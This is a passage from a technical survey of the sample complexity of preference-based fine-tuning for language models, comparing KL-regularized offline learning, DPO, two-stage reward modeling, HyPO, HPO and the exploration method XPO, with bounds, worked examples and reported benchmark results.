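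Earlier analyses either got the $1/\varepsilon$ rate by requiring good coverage of every candidate policy, or required coverage of only the optimal policy and got $1/\varepsilon^2$. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, were the first to get $1/\varepsilon$ with coverage of the optimal policy alone. Their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the fitted reward and uses the result in the closed-form solution. They also prove that the sample size must grow in proportion to the coverage measure $C(\pi^\star_\beta)$. Their main analysis assumes that the learner observes noisy numerical rewards, but they extend it to Bradley-Terry comparisons with a similar rate.

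The fast rate holds only when $\beta$ is large enough compared with $\varepsilon$. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, found the exact boundary for problems with finitely many prompts and responses and observed rewards. They estimate each response's reward by its average and subtract a penalty proportional to one over the square root of the number of times it appears. Up to logarithmic factors, their upper and lower bounds agree that the necessary number of samples is

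$$n \;\approx\; \frac{K\,C(\pi^\star_\beta)}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},$$

where $K$ is the number of prompt-response combinations. Compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$, the saving is a factor of $\beta/\varepsilon$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a developer who wants accuracy 0.01 needs a tenth as many samples, and one who is content with 0.1 saves nothing.

These results are compatible with the claim that KL regularization fails to prevent overoptimization, because Huang and colleagues measure plain reward. The policy that maximizes $J_\beta$ can fall short of another policy in plain reward by up to $\beta$ times the other policy's KL divergence from the reference. In the two-response example of the previous section, always giving the good response has a KL divergence of 4.6. Using this bound to guarantee plain reward within 0.01 of that policy's requires a $\beta$ of about 0.002. This is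 below $\varepsilon$, and in that range the rate is again $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Other penalties change the conditions. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) gives a pessimistic algorithm with a $1/\varepsilon$ rate when the penalty is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. For penalties with stronger curvature, such as chi-squared, Zhao and colleagues get $1/\varepsilon$ with no coverage condition and no pessimistic estimate. These penalties are already so large for poorly covered responses that the target policy itself avoids them.

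*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Andrew Liu, 2026) extends the theory to tasks with several steps and unpredictable outcomes, again with observed rewards. If about $H$ steps matter and each has a reward of at most 1, the necessary sample size is multiplied by at least $H^3$. Liu's pessimistic algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors when $\beta$ is at least $1.4H$, a very heavy penalty that exceeds the total reward available. For smaller $\beta$, he proves an upper bound with a factor of $H^4$, or $H^3$ once every relevant step has enough data.

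Pessimism isn't strictly necessary for a $1/\varepsilon$ rate. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) obtains that rate from the unmodified estimate, but with a sample bound that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. This growth matters when $\beta$ is small. Andrew Liu constructs problems with many rarely seen actions in which the unmodified estimate loses a constant fraction of the achievable reward once $\beta$ is below the order of $H/\log n$, while his pessimistic algorithm succeeds on the same data. DPO fails in the four-response problem at a threshold of the same $1/\log n$ form.

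## Reward model, direct optimization or a hybrid: which needs fewer comparisons

DPO and the older two-stage pipeline can use the same comparisons to pursue the same objective. The two-stage pipeline first trains a reward model on the comparisons, then uses it to score new responses from the policy, which takes computation but no extra labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source studies in which this approach consistently outperformed training on a fixed dataset. The reason isn't obvious, since the reward model's information about preferences comes only from the comparisons.

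### When the two routes give the same policy

Reward modeling and DPO need the same number of comparisons if the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \omega^\top\phi(x,y)$, as in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, and every candidate policy has the form $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta^\top\phi}$. DPO's implicit reward is then $\beta\theta^\top\phi$ plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. DPO therefore minimizes the reward model's loss with $\beta\theta$ in place of $\omega$, so both methods find the same weights. The closed-form solution to the KL-regularized objective turns the fitted reward into DPO's policy.

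Swamy and colleagues prove a more general version. The two routes return the same policy from any dataset, even one that is small or has poor coverage, if the reward models and the policies' implicit rewards form the same class of functions, the policy class contains the policy that fits the comparisons best, and both optimizations run to completion.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, let the classes differ, with $d_R$ features for the reward and $d_P$ for the policy. Leaving out coverage factors, they bound the shortfall in $J_\beta$ by

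$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\;\text{(two-stage)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\;\text{(DPO)}.$$

With 1,000 features for each method and $\beta = 0.1$, the bounds cross at 100,000 comparisons, and DPO's is lower beyond that. Nika and colleagues read this as an advantage for DPO on large datasets. But if both methods use the same features and $\beta$, their policies are also the same, so the gap must come from the proofs. The two-stage bound uses the square-root rate of Zhu and colleagues, while the DPO bound uses the curvature of the KL penalty, which can give a $1/n$ rate for either method.

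The finding about dimension is more robust. To do well on reward alone, DPO needs a $\beta$ of about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, where $d_P$ is the number of policy features and $n$ the number of comparisons. Its shortfall in reward is then of the same order. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows with $d_P$ for DPO, and with the number of reward features, $d_R$, for two-stage training. If the policy needs 1,000 features and the reward only 100, two-stage training needs about a tenth as many comparisons as DPO.

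### Coverage of every policy, or only of nearby ones

The approaches can also give different results when the data omit some responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show this in *The Importance of Online Data* with an example of three responses. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B half the time each and never produces C, and that A and B have equal rewards. The optimal policy then also produces A and B half the time each.

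Now suppose a policy's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both A and B. The error doesn't show up in comparisons between A and B, because it cancels in the difference. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a probability ratio, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. They now add up to 0.905, so the other 9.5% must go to C. The reference policy never produces C, so the KL divergence is infinite and $J_\beta$ is minus infinity. More comparisons don't help, because none of them will include C.

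A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the loss would be finite. If the reference probability of C were $10^{-20}$, the KL penalty would be about 0.4, not counting any harm from C itself.

Two-stage training avoids this failure because its policy multiplies the reference probabilities, and a response with probability zero stays at zero. More generally, if the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. The data then need to cover only the policies within that distance, a condition called partial coverage. DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the data cover every possible policy. Write $C_{\text{glo}}$ for the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over all policies and $C_{\text{KL}}$ for the largest ratio over the nearby ones. Up to factors that depend on the reward range, Song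 and colleagues' bounds imply

$$n_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{C_{\text{glo}}^2\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{two-stage}} \approx \frac{C_{\text{KL}}^2\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of reward models.

$C_{\text{KL}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$, but it can still be very large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the permitted KL divergence is 20, which allows a policy to put all its probability on a response that the reference policy gives twice in a billion samples. Covering the optimal policy alone is enough for the pessimistic losses, but Song and colleagues conjecture that it would not be enough for two-stage training with a KL penalty. Their result also depends on the bound on the reward model's scores, because a reward model that could give C an unlimited score would fail just as DPO does. This assumption is reasonable, since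 developers usually clip or normalize rewards.

A bigger problem with the example is that it treats C as unrelated to A and B. A neural network may be able to judge an unseen response by the features that response shares with those it has seen. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 features and drew 10,000 comparisons from only 50 of them. DPO and two-stage training both raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. When they instead simulated 500 unrelated responses and compared only half of them, DPO moved probability onto the other half, about which it had no information. Comparisons for language models therefore probably need to cover the relevant features, but not every response.

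### HyPO: a penalty on unlabeled responses

The counterexample suggests a repair. If one could discard every policy with a KL divergence above $2R'/\beta$ and run DPO on the rest, partial coverage would be enough. Nobody can sort through the policies of a language model this way, so Song and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty. They call the result hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

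DPO is derived from an objective that already contains the penalty, but its loss evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset. The KL divergence is an average over responses the policy itself generates, so HyPO samples two new responses to each prompt from the current policy and lowers the probability of those that have become much more likely than they were under the reference. In the example, C would soon appear among these samples. The samples don't require labels or a reward model.

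Song and colleagues tested HyPO in 2024 on Reddit summaries, using two Pythia models and about 93,000 comparisons from the TL;DR dataset. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
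| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The theory predicts the lower divergence. The gain in win rate is fairly clear for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is less than two standard deviations of the individual runs.

In another test, HyPO and DPO were each used to train the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but the model had scored 8.10 before this training. HyPO also had a penalty on long responses that DPO lacked, so the KL term may not account for all of its advantage over DPO. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and three with DPO.

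Both methods were trained on the same comparisons, so these tests don't measure whether one needs fewer. HyPO still performed worse than published results for PPO, the usual two-stage method. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that coverage doesn't explain everything, and suggested that a separate reward model might generalize better.

### What the reward model adds

Swamy and colleagues, three of whom had worked on HyPO, followed up on that suggestion with Pythia models and the same summarization task. They used the DPO loss for both routes to rule out differences between optimizers. For the direct route, they trained the policy on the human comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint, and had the policy write 25 summaries of each post. They then used the DPO loss to train the policy on pairs made up of the highest-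 and lowest-scoring summaries of each post.

Training with the reward model clearly won at an equal number of gradient steps, as judged by GPT-4o. It also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels, and the gain was larger than that from a second pass of DPO over the human comparisons.

Several explanations fared badly in these experiments:

- **Regularization.** Both routes used the same method of staying close to a reference policy, so the weakness that HyPO repairs cannot account for the whole gap.
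- **Easier optimization.** Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find even if they contain no new information. But adding enough prompts to nearly triple the generated training set barely changed the win rate.
- **More varied data.** Reward models might make better use of comparisons from many sources. But when all the training responses came from one fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, a round with the reward model still improved the DPO policy.

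However, when trained on the same data, the separate reward model predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. Replacing its single score with a sum of the policy's token log-probabilities made it less accurate, and measuring those log-probabilities relative to the reference policy, as DPO does, reduced accuracy further. The more accurate models were also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

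Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward is simpler than the policy, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. In their maze example, learning a reward requires seeing only that people prefer paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while learning a policy directly requires evidence about which way to turn at every junction. If fitting the reward model produces a simple reward, the second stage has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies.

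In support of this, Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as models of the same size. Google DeepMind's failed attempts in 2026 to do without a reward model are also consistent with the idea. But the argument also depends on neural networks learning simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones, and for that Swamy and colleagues rely on other research. Their experiments make the explanation plausible by weakening the alternatives, but they didn't vary the number of human comparisons, which would have been a more direct test.

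### A provable saving, and a test of it

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, supply both a theorem and such a test. Their starting point is that a language model writes one token at a time. A reward model can wait for the complete response $y$ before scoring it, but the policy has to choose the first token while the rest is still open. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $e^{q^\star/\beta}$, where

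$$q^\star(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations from }\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

and $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including that token.

Suppose that after a certain first token, the reference policy produces a response of reward 1 with probability 0.01 and a response of reward 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 0.1$, the token's $q^\star$ is 0.54. If the probability were 0.1, $q^\star$ would be 0.77, even though each response's reward would be the same. DPO therefore has to learn a mixture of people's preferences and the reference policy's probabilities.

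The theorem concerns responses of two tokens. The part of the reward that depends on the first token alone uses only $k$ of $d$ features, but the corresponding part of the optimal policy can use all of them, because it includes the value of what comes next. The mean squared error of the fitted reward differences is then of the order of

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\;\;\text{(reward model)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d}{n}\;\;\text{(DPO)}.$$

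No estimator can improve on DPO's rate once $n$ is at least about $d^2$. The gap remains even when the two classes both contain the right answer and have the same number of parameters.

The saving depends on $k$. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, and ignoring constants, that would cut the number of comparisons by a factor of roughly 2 to 3.5. The reward model also needs an estimator that searches for the best set of $k$ features, and this search is usually too slow to run. A practical alternative has a guaranteed error of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies. The proof doesn't extend to three or more tokens, though the reasoning about $q^\star$ does.

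Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint, once on labels for the better response and once on labels for the safer one. With both sets of labels, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. This is the most direct evidence that a separate reward model needs fewer comparisons, but the test used a very small model and measured the quality of the reward, not of the final policy.

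### When a model class lacks the right answer

A simpler target doesn't help if the reward model can't represent it. Shi and colleagues work out what each route would achieve with unlimited comparisons, so that any shortfall comes from limits on what the model classes can represent.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Both routes reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; two-stage training may fall short |
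| Policy class does not | Two-stage training finds the best available policy; DPO may fall short | Either may win; they tie if the classes match |

When no available policy is optimal, two-stage training selects the policy with the highest $J_\beta$, while DPO selects the one that best predicts choices between the reference policy's responses, which may have a lower $J_\beta$. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own responses doesn't always remove this difference in $J_\beta$, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO's loss closer to $J_\beta$. New comparisons can help when the reward-model and policy classes are equivalent but both inadequate, and DPO that uses them may then outperform both two-stage training and the original DPO.

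Nika and colleagues analyze the opposite problem, where even the best available reward model is wrong by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ on some response. Their bound for two-stage training then includes an extra $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ that no number of comparisons removes. For DPO, the corresponding term shrinks if developers lower $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the policy class contains the optimum.

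Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. The results fit the table, but they concern model capacity and are of little use for estimating how many labels either route needs.

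In practice, a reward model can apparently be quite small before this becomes a problem. Shi and colleagues mention that OpenAI's InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

### Mixing old comparisons with new ones

Developers often have old comparisons and can afford some new ones. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) studies how much the old comparisons reduce the number of new labels needed. Its algorithm, HPO, collects new labels, unlike the similarly named HyPO, which adds unlabeled responses to a fixed dataset. In each round, HPO gets a label for one new pair, draws $m$ pairs from the old dataset, and fits the policy to these and all the new comparisons so far. The loss is DPO's plus the exploration term of Xie and colleagues, and HPO is identical to their algorithm when $m = 0$.

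For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, let $d_{\text{hyb}}$ be the number of directions in feature space that the old comparisons hardly test. If $m$ is of the same order as the number of new comparisons $T$, then up to logarithmic factors

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}.$$

The number of new comparisons therefore grows like $d\,d_{\text{hyb}}/\varepsilon^2$. If there are 100 features and the old data cover 80 directions well, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is 20 and the bound on new comparisons falls to a fifth of what it would be with no useful old data. The old responses needn't be good, as long as they differ in informative ways. Setting $m$ too small wastes the old data, and setting it too large limits exploration.

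Bose and colleagues also prove that any purely offline or purely online algorithm needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons on some problems. Their proof simulates each comparison with two noisy observations of reward, which is possible if the noise has a suitable distribution, so an algorithm that needed too few comparisons would break known limits on learning from noisy rewards. When the old data test no direction well, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ equals $d$, and HPO's bound matches this lower bound in its dependence on $d$ and $\varepsilon$. But there is no known lower bound for learners that combine both kinds of data, so $d\,d_{\text{hyb}}$ may not be the best possible.

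The saving applies only to new labels, so someone who also had to pay for the old ones might save nothing overall. The bound doesn't include the size of the old dataset, but drawing the same noisy label repeatedly adds no information, so the guarantee is probably reliable only when there are at least about as many old comparisons as new ones.

Bose and colleagues' only experiment is a simulation with 500 possible responses and rewards that are linear in 100 features. They gave HPO 500 old comparisons, too few for the offline algorithms to find a good policy. They then compared HPO with online algorithms at equal total numbers of comparisons, starting with 250 new labels for HPO and 750 for the online algorithms. HPO had the smaller shortfall. This supports the prediction that old comparisons can make new ones more useful, but the simulation satisfies the theory's assumptions and involves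 no language model.

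## Exploratory Preference Optimization: an exploration term added to DPO

On-policy sampling doesn't help while the model produces no good responses to compare. Xie and colleagues call such sampling passive exploration because only the model's own randomness produces new responses. Their algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss to push the model away from responses the reference policy already gives. They posted the paper in May 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

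### How passive exploration fails

Online DPO refits the policy after every label and draws both responses of the next pair from the new policy. Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound for it. For any $\beta$ below $(\log 2)/8$, or about 0.087, they construct a problem in which every policy that online DPO produces in the first

$$T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds can fall at least 1/8 short of the optimum in $J_\beta$. The probability of this failure is at least a quarter, however small $\beta$ is. The formula gives only 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, but 259 at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

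The problem has one prompt and two responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward ½. The reference policy gives the good response with probability $p = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is 1 in 518 at $\beta = 0.02$. The learner chooses between only two policies, the reference policy and the optimal one. While every pair contains the ordinary response twice, both policies have the same DPO loss, $\log 2$ per comparison, so online DPO can keep returning the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.02$, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 259 pairs contains the good response. A policy that always gave the good response would have reward 1 and a KL penalty of $\beta\log(1/p) = 1/8$, for a net value of 7/8, compared with about ½ for the reference policy.

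The proof assumes that the learner breaks ties in favor of the reference policy. This is realistic, because training starts from the reference policy and a pair of identical responses gives DPO no gradient. The exponential growth arises because the construction makes the good response rarer as $\beta$ falls. With a fixed reference policy that gives the good response 1% of the time, online DPO needs about 50 pairs to find it at any $\beta$, although a smaller $\beta$ makes rarer responses worth finding.

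In the published version, Xie and colleagues show that the problem can arise with any reference policy. Given a reference policy over $K$ responses, they assign reward 1 to the policy's least likely response and 0 to the rest. Online DPO can then fail for $K/2$ rounds if $K$ is between 4 and $e^{1/(8\beta)}$.

### How a policy can be optimistic

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means acting on the most favorable reward estimate that fits the data. The learner earns a high reward if the estimate is right and gets feedback that corrects it if not. Standard optimistic methods need a set of plausible reward models, as pessimistic maximum likelihood does. XPO avoids this by treating the policy as a reward model, as DPO does.

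Write $h_\pi(x,y)$ for $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. By the closed-form solution, any policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward

$$r_\pi(x,y) = h_\pi(x,y) + V_\pi(x),$$

where $V_\pi(x)$ is the value of $J_\beta$ that $\pi$ would achieve on the prompt if $r_\pi$ were the true reward. An optimistic learner wants this value to be high, but it cancels in every comparison.

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, resolve the ambiguity by fixing the average reward of some chosen policy at zero. If that policy is the reference policy, then

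$$V_\pi(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[h_\pi(x,y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

Because the constant doesn't depend on $\pi$, a policy that gives less probability to typical reference responses implies a greater improvement over them. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the optimistic choice has the lowest average log-probability on reference responses. Xie and colleagues derive the same term through a different argument that follows the response token by token.

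### The algorithm

In each round, XPO takes a new prompt $x$, draws one response from the current policy $\pi^{(t)}$ and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy, and asks for a label. It then chooses the next policy by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{s\le t}\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(x_s,y_{w,s}) - h_\pi(x_s,y_{l,s})\big) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{s\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_s\mid x_s).$$

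The first sum is the DPO loss on all the comparisons so far. The second lowers the probability of the reference responses, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. At the end, the learner keeps the best policy found in any round.

On the two-response problem at $\beta = 0.02$, the first pair almost certainly contains the ordinary response twice, so the optimal and reference policies have the same DPO loss. But the log-probability of that response is about $-18.75$ under the optimal policy and almost 0 under the reference policy. Any positive $\alpha$ therefore breaks the tie in favor of the optimal policy, and the next pair compares the good response with the ordinary one.

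Drawing one response from the reference policy matters because if both came from a policy that nearly always gives one answer, most pairs would contain that answer twice, and those pairs' labels would provide no evidence about whether it beats the alternative. Xie and colleagues warn that sampling both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small $\beta$, even if the reference policy has good coverage. The guarantee allows other fixed policies in place of the reference policy.

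The exploration term's strength $\alpha$ also has to be chosen correctly. Suppose the two responses are equally good, so the reference policy is already optimal. XPO still tries the other candidate policy, whose implied reward for the rare response is too high by ½. Each comparison between the two responses then adds about 0.031 more, on average, to that candidate's DPO loss than to the reference policy's. The exploration term subtracts $18.75\alpha$ from this difference each round. If $\alpha$ is above 0.0016, the comparisons never outweigh the exploration term, and XPO stays with the wrong policy. With a smaller $\alpha$, it keeps returning to the wrong policy in some rounds, about 6% of them at $\alpha = 0.0001$. The theory therefore sets $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the planned number of rounds.

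### The guarantee and its assumptions

With a suitable $\alpha$, Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

XPO's bound depends on coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)$, instead of the reference policy's coverage. Coverability is at most 2 in the two-response problem, so the bound doesn't contain the factor $e^{1/(8\beta)}$ that makes online DPO fail.

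The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, that the policy class contains $\pi^\star_\beta$, and that $h_\pi$ stays between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ for every policy and response. It also assumes that the current state and the model's next token fully determine the next state. This holds when a model writes text, because each token is added to the end of what came before. It fails if a user's unpredictable reply comes in the middle, and Xie and colleagues doubt that the DPO loss suits such cases without further changes.

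The reward range and coverability can each make the bound very large. Solving the bound for $T$ squares the exponential factor, so the number of comparisons grows with $e^{4R_{\max}}$, which is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and 163,000 for a range of 3. (A later algorithm, SE-POPO, removes this exponential dependence.) Coverability grows with the number of responses if the policies in the class can each concentrate on a different response. XPO therefore saves labels only when its candidate policies overlap or when learning about one response helps to judge others. Xie and colleagues prove a more general version of the bound for the second case. For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, it replaces coverability with a quantity of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors.

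The published version analyzes large batches, for which the number of policy updates grows like $V_{\max}C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $V_{\max} = 1$, coverability 2 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 20 updates, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total number of comparisons still grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, because each batch must be larger.

### The proof in outline

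The proof begins with an exact formula for any policy's shortfall. For a pair of responses $y$ and $\tilde y$, let $\Delta_\pi(y,\tilde y)$ be the error in the reward difference that the policy implies, $[h_\pi(y) - h_\pi(\tilde y)] - [r(y) - r(\tilde y)]$. Then

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y)}{\pi^\star_\beta(\tilde y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta_\pi(y,\tilde y)\big].$$

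The logarithmic term, which the exploration term keeps low, is negative or zero if the policy implies at least as much improvement over the reference policy as the true optimum offers. The other term is the average error on pairs with one response from $\pi$ and one from the reference policy, which is why XPO collects pairs of this kind.

A new policy's errors matter on its own responses, but the data come from earlier policies. Coverability relates the errors on these two sets of responses. A response counts as familiar once the earlier policies' probabilities of giving it add up to $C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)$ times its probability under the best data-collecting distribution. Xie and colleagues show that the expected number of unfamiliar responses is at most $2C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)$ over a run of any length. For familiar responses, a small error on past data implies a small error on new data.

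The last step is to show that XPO keeps both the logarithmic term and the past error small. Both are zero for the optimal policy. XPO minimizes a noisy estimate of a weighted sum of the two, so the true sum for the policy it chooses can exceed zero only by the size of the noise. Balancing the terms with $\alpha$ gives an average shortfall of order $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\log|\Pi|/T}$, ignoring the reward factors and smaller logarithms.

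### The cost of finding the minimum

The theorem assumes that the learner can minimize the XPO loss exactly. For policies of the form $\pi_\theta\propto e^{\theta^\top\phi/\beta}$, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. XPO adds a multiple of $\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y)$, which is concave in $\theta$ and can make the loss non-convex. Xie and colleagues note that the combined loss is still convex when $\beta$ is large compared with the reward range. They expect the minimization to get harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, which is where exploration should save the most labels.

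This helps to reconcile XPO's guarantee with Foster and colleagues' lower bound on the number of responses an algorithm must draw, which can grow with the reference policy's coverage coefficient. That coefficient is about 268,000 in the two-response problem at $\beta = 0.01$. XPO appears to avoid drawing so many responses because it finds the good one almost at once, but it can do this only because it was given a list of two candidate policies that includes the optimal one. A neural network has no such list. The exploration term lowers the probability of ordinary responses without indicating which of the many alternatives should become more likely. The model still has to find one worth labelling, and the theorem doesn't count the computation this takes.

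### The test on Llama 3

The May 2024 version of the paper includes an experiment with a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. A preference model simulated the annotator. The baseline was iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of comparisons from each policy before updating it. Both methods ran for three rounds, with about 20,000 prompts per round and one pair of responses per prompt.

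The algorithm in the experiment differed from the one in the theorem in several ways:

- It used three large batches, instead of a new policy after each comparison.
- It drew both responses from the current policy, the practice that Xie and colleagues warn against. The exploration term lowered the probability of these responses instead of the reference policy's.
- The values of $\alpha$ were $10^{-5}$ in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third, so the last round was ordinary iterative DPO.
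- The exploration term used log-ratios clipped to between $-500$ and $500$, for stability.

The experiment set $\beta$ to 0.1, slightly too high for the lower bound, which applies only up to 0.087. That limit depends on the scale of the rewards. The bound's construction has a reward gap of ½, so the good response wins 62% of the time. With a gap of 3, or a 95% win rate, the limit rises to 0.52, and at $\beta = 0.1$ online DPO can fail for about 900 comparisons. The experiment collected far more than that, so its results can't confirm or refute the prediction that passive exploration fails.

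| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08% | 9.4% | 73.46% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.27% | 19.2% | 77.79% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 23.68% | 20.1% | 72.10% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.33% | 24.9% | 72.93% |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14% | 18.7% | 76.57% |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.65% | 23.2% | 75.51% |
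| XPO, round 3 | 29.35% | 27.2% | 75.97% |

XPO finished 2.0 points ahead on AlpacaEval and 2.3 points ahead on Arena-Hard, which both test chat responses. But Xie and colleagues warn that retraining with a different random seed can shift the win rate on either test by as much as 3 to 4 points. A two-point gap between single runs is therefore weak evidence that exploration helped.

The size of the exploration term is another reason to doubt that it accounts for the gain. At the start of training, DPO pushes the log-probability of a preferred response upward with a weight of $\beta/2 = 0.05$. In the loss as written, the exploration term pushes it downward with a weight of $10^{-5}$, which is 5,000 times smaller. Small pushes can add up, since the exploration term lowers both responses while DPO raises one and lowers the other, but a term this weak would still have to be remarkably effective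 to produce the gain.

Xie and colleagues also report that XPO performed comparably to a publicly released model trained from the same starting point with four times as many generated responses. The released model's developers generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst, while XPO used only two. XPO scored higher than that model on Arena-Hard (27.2% against 23.1%) and lower on AlpacaEval (29.35% against 31.7%). But iterative DPO without exploration used as few responses as XPO and also beat the released model on Arena-Hard, with 24.9%, so the exploration term alone can't explain why XPO needed fewer responses.

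The published version leaves the experiment out and describes the paper's focus as purely theoretical.

### VPO and SELM

Two other groups proposed nearly the same term in the same week. Mei and colleagues call their algorithm value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, call theirs SELM. They begin with a reward model that should both fit the comparisons and give some response a very high reward, then convert it into a loss for the policy, as DPO does.

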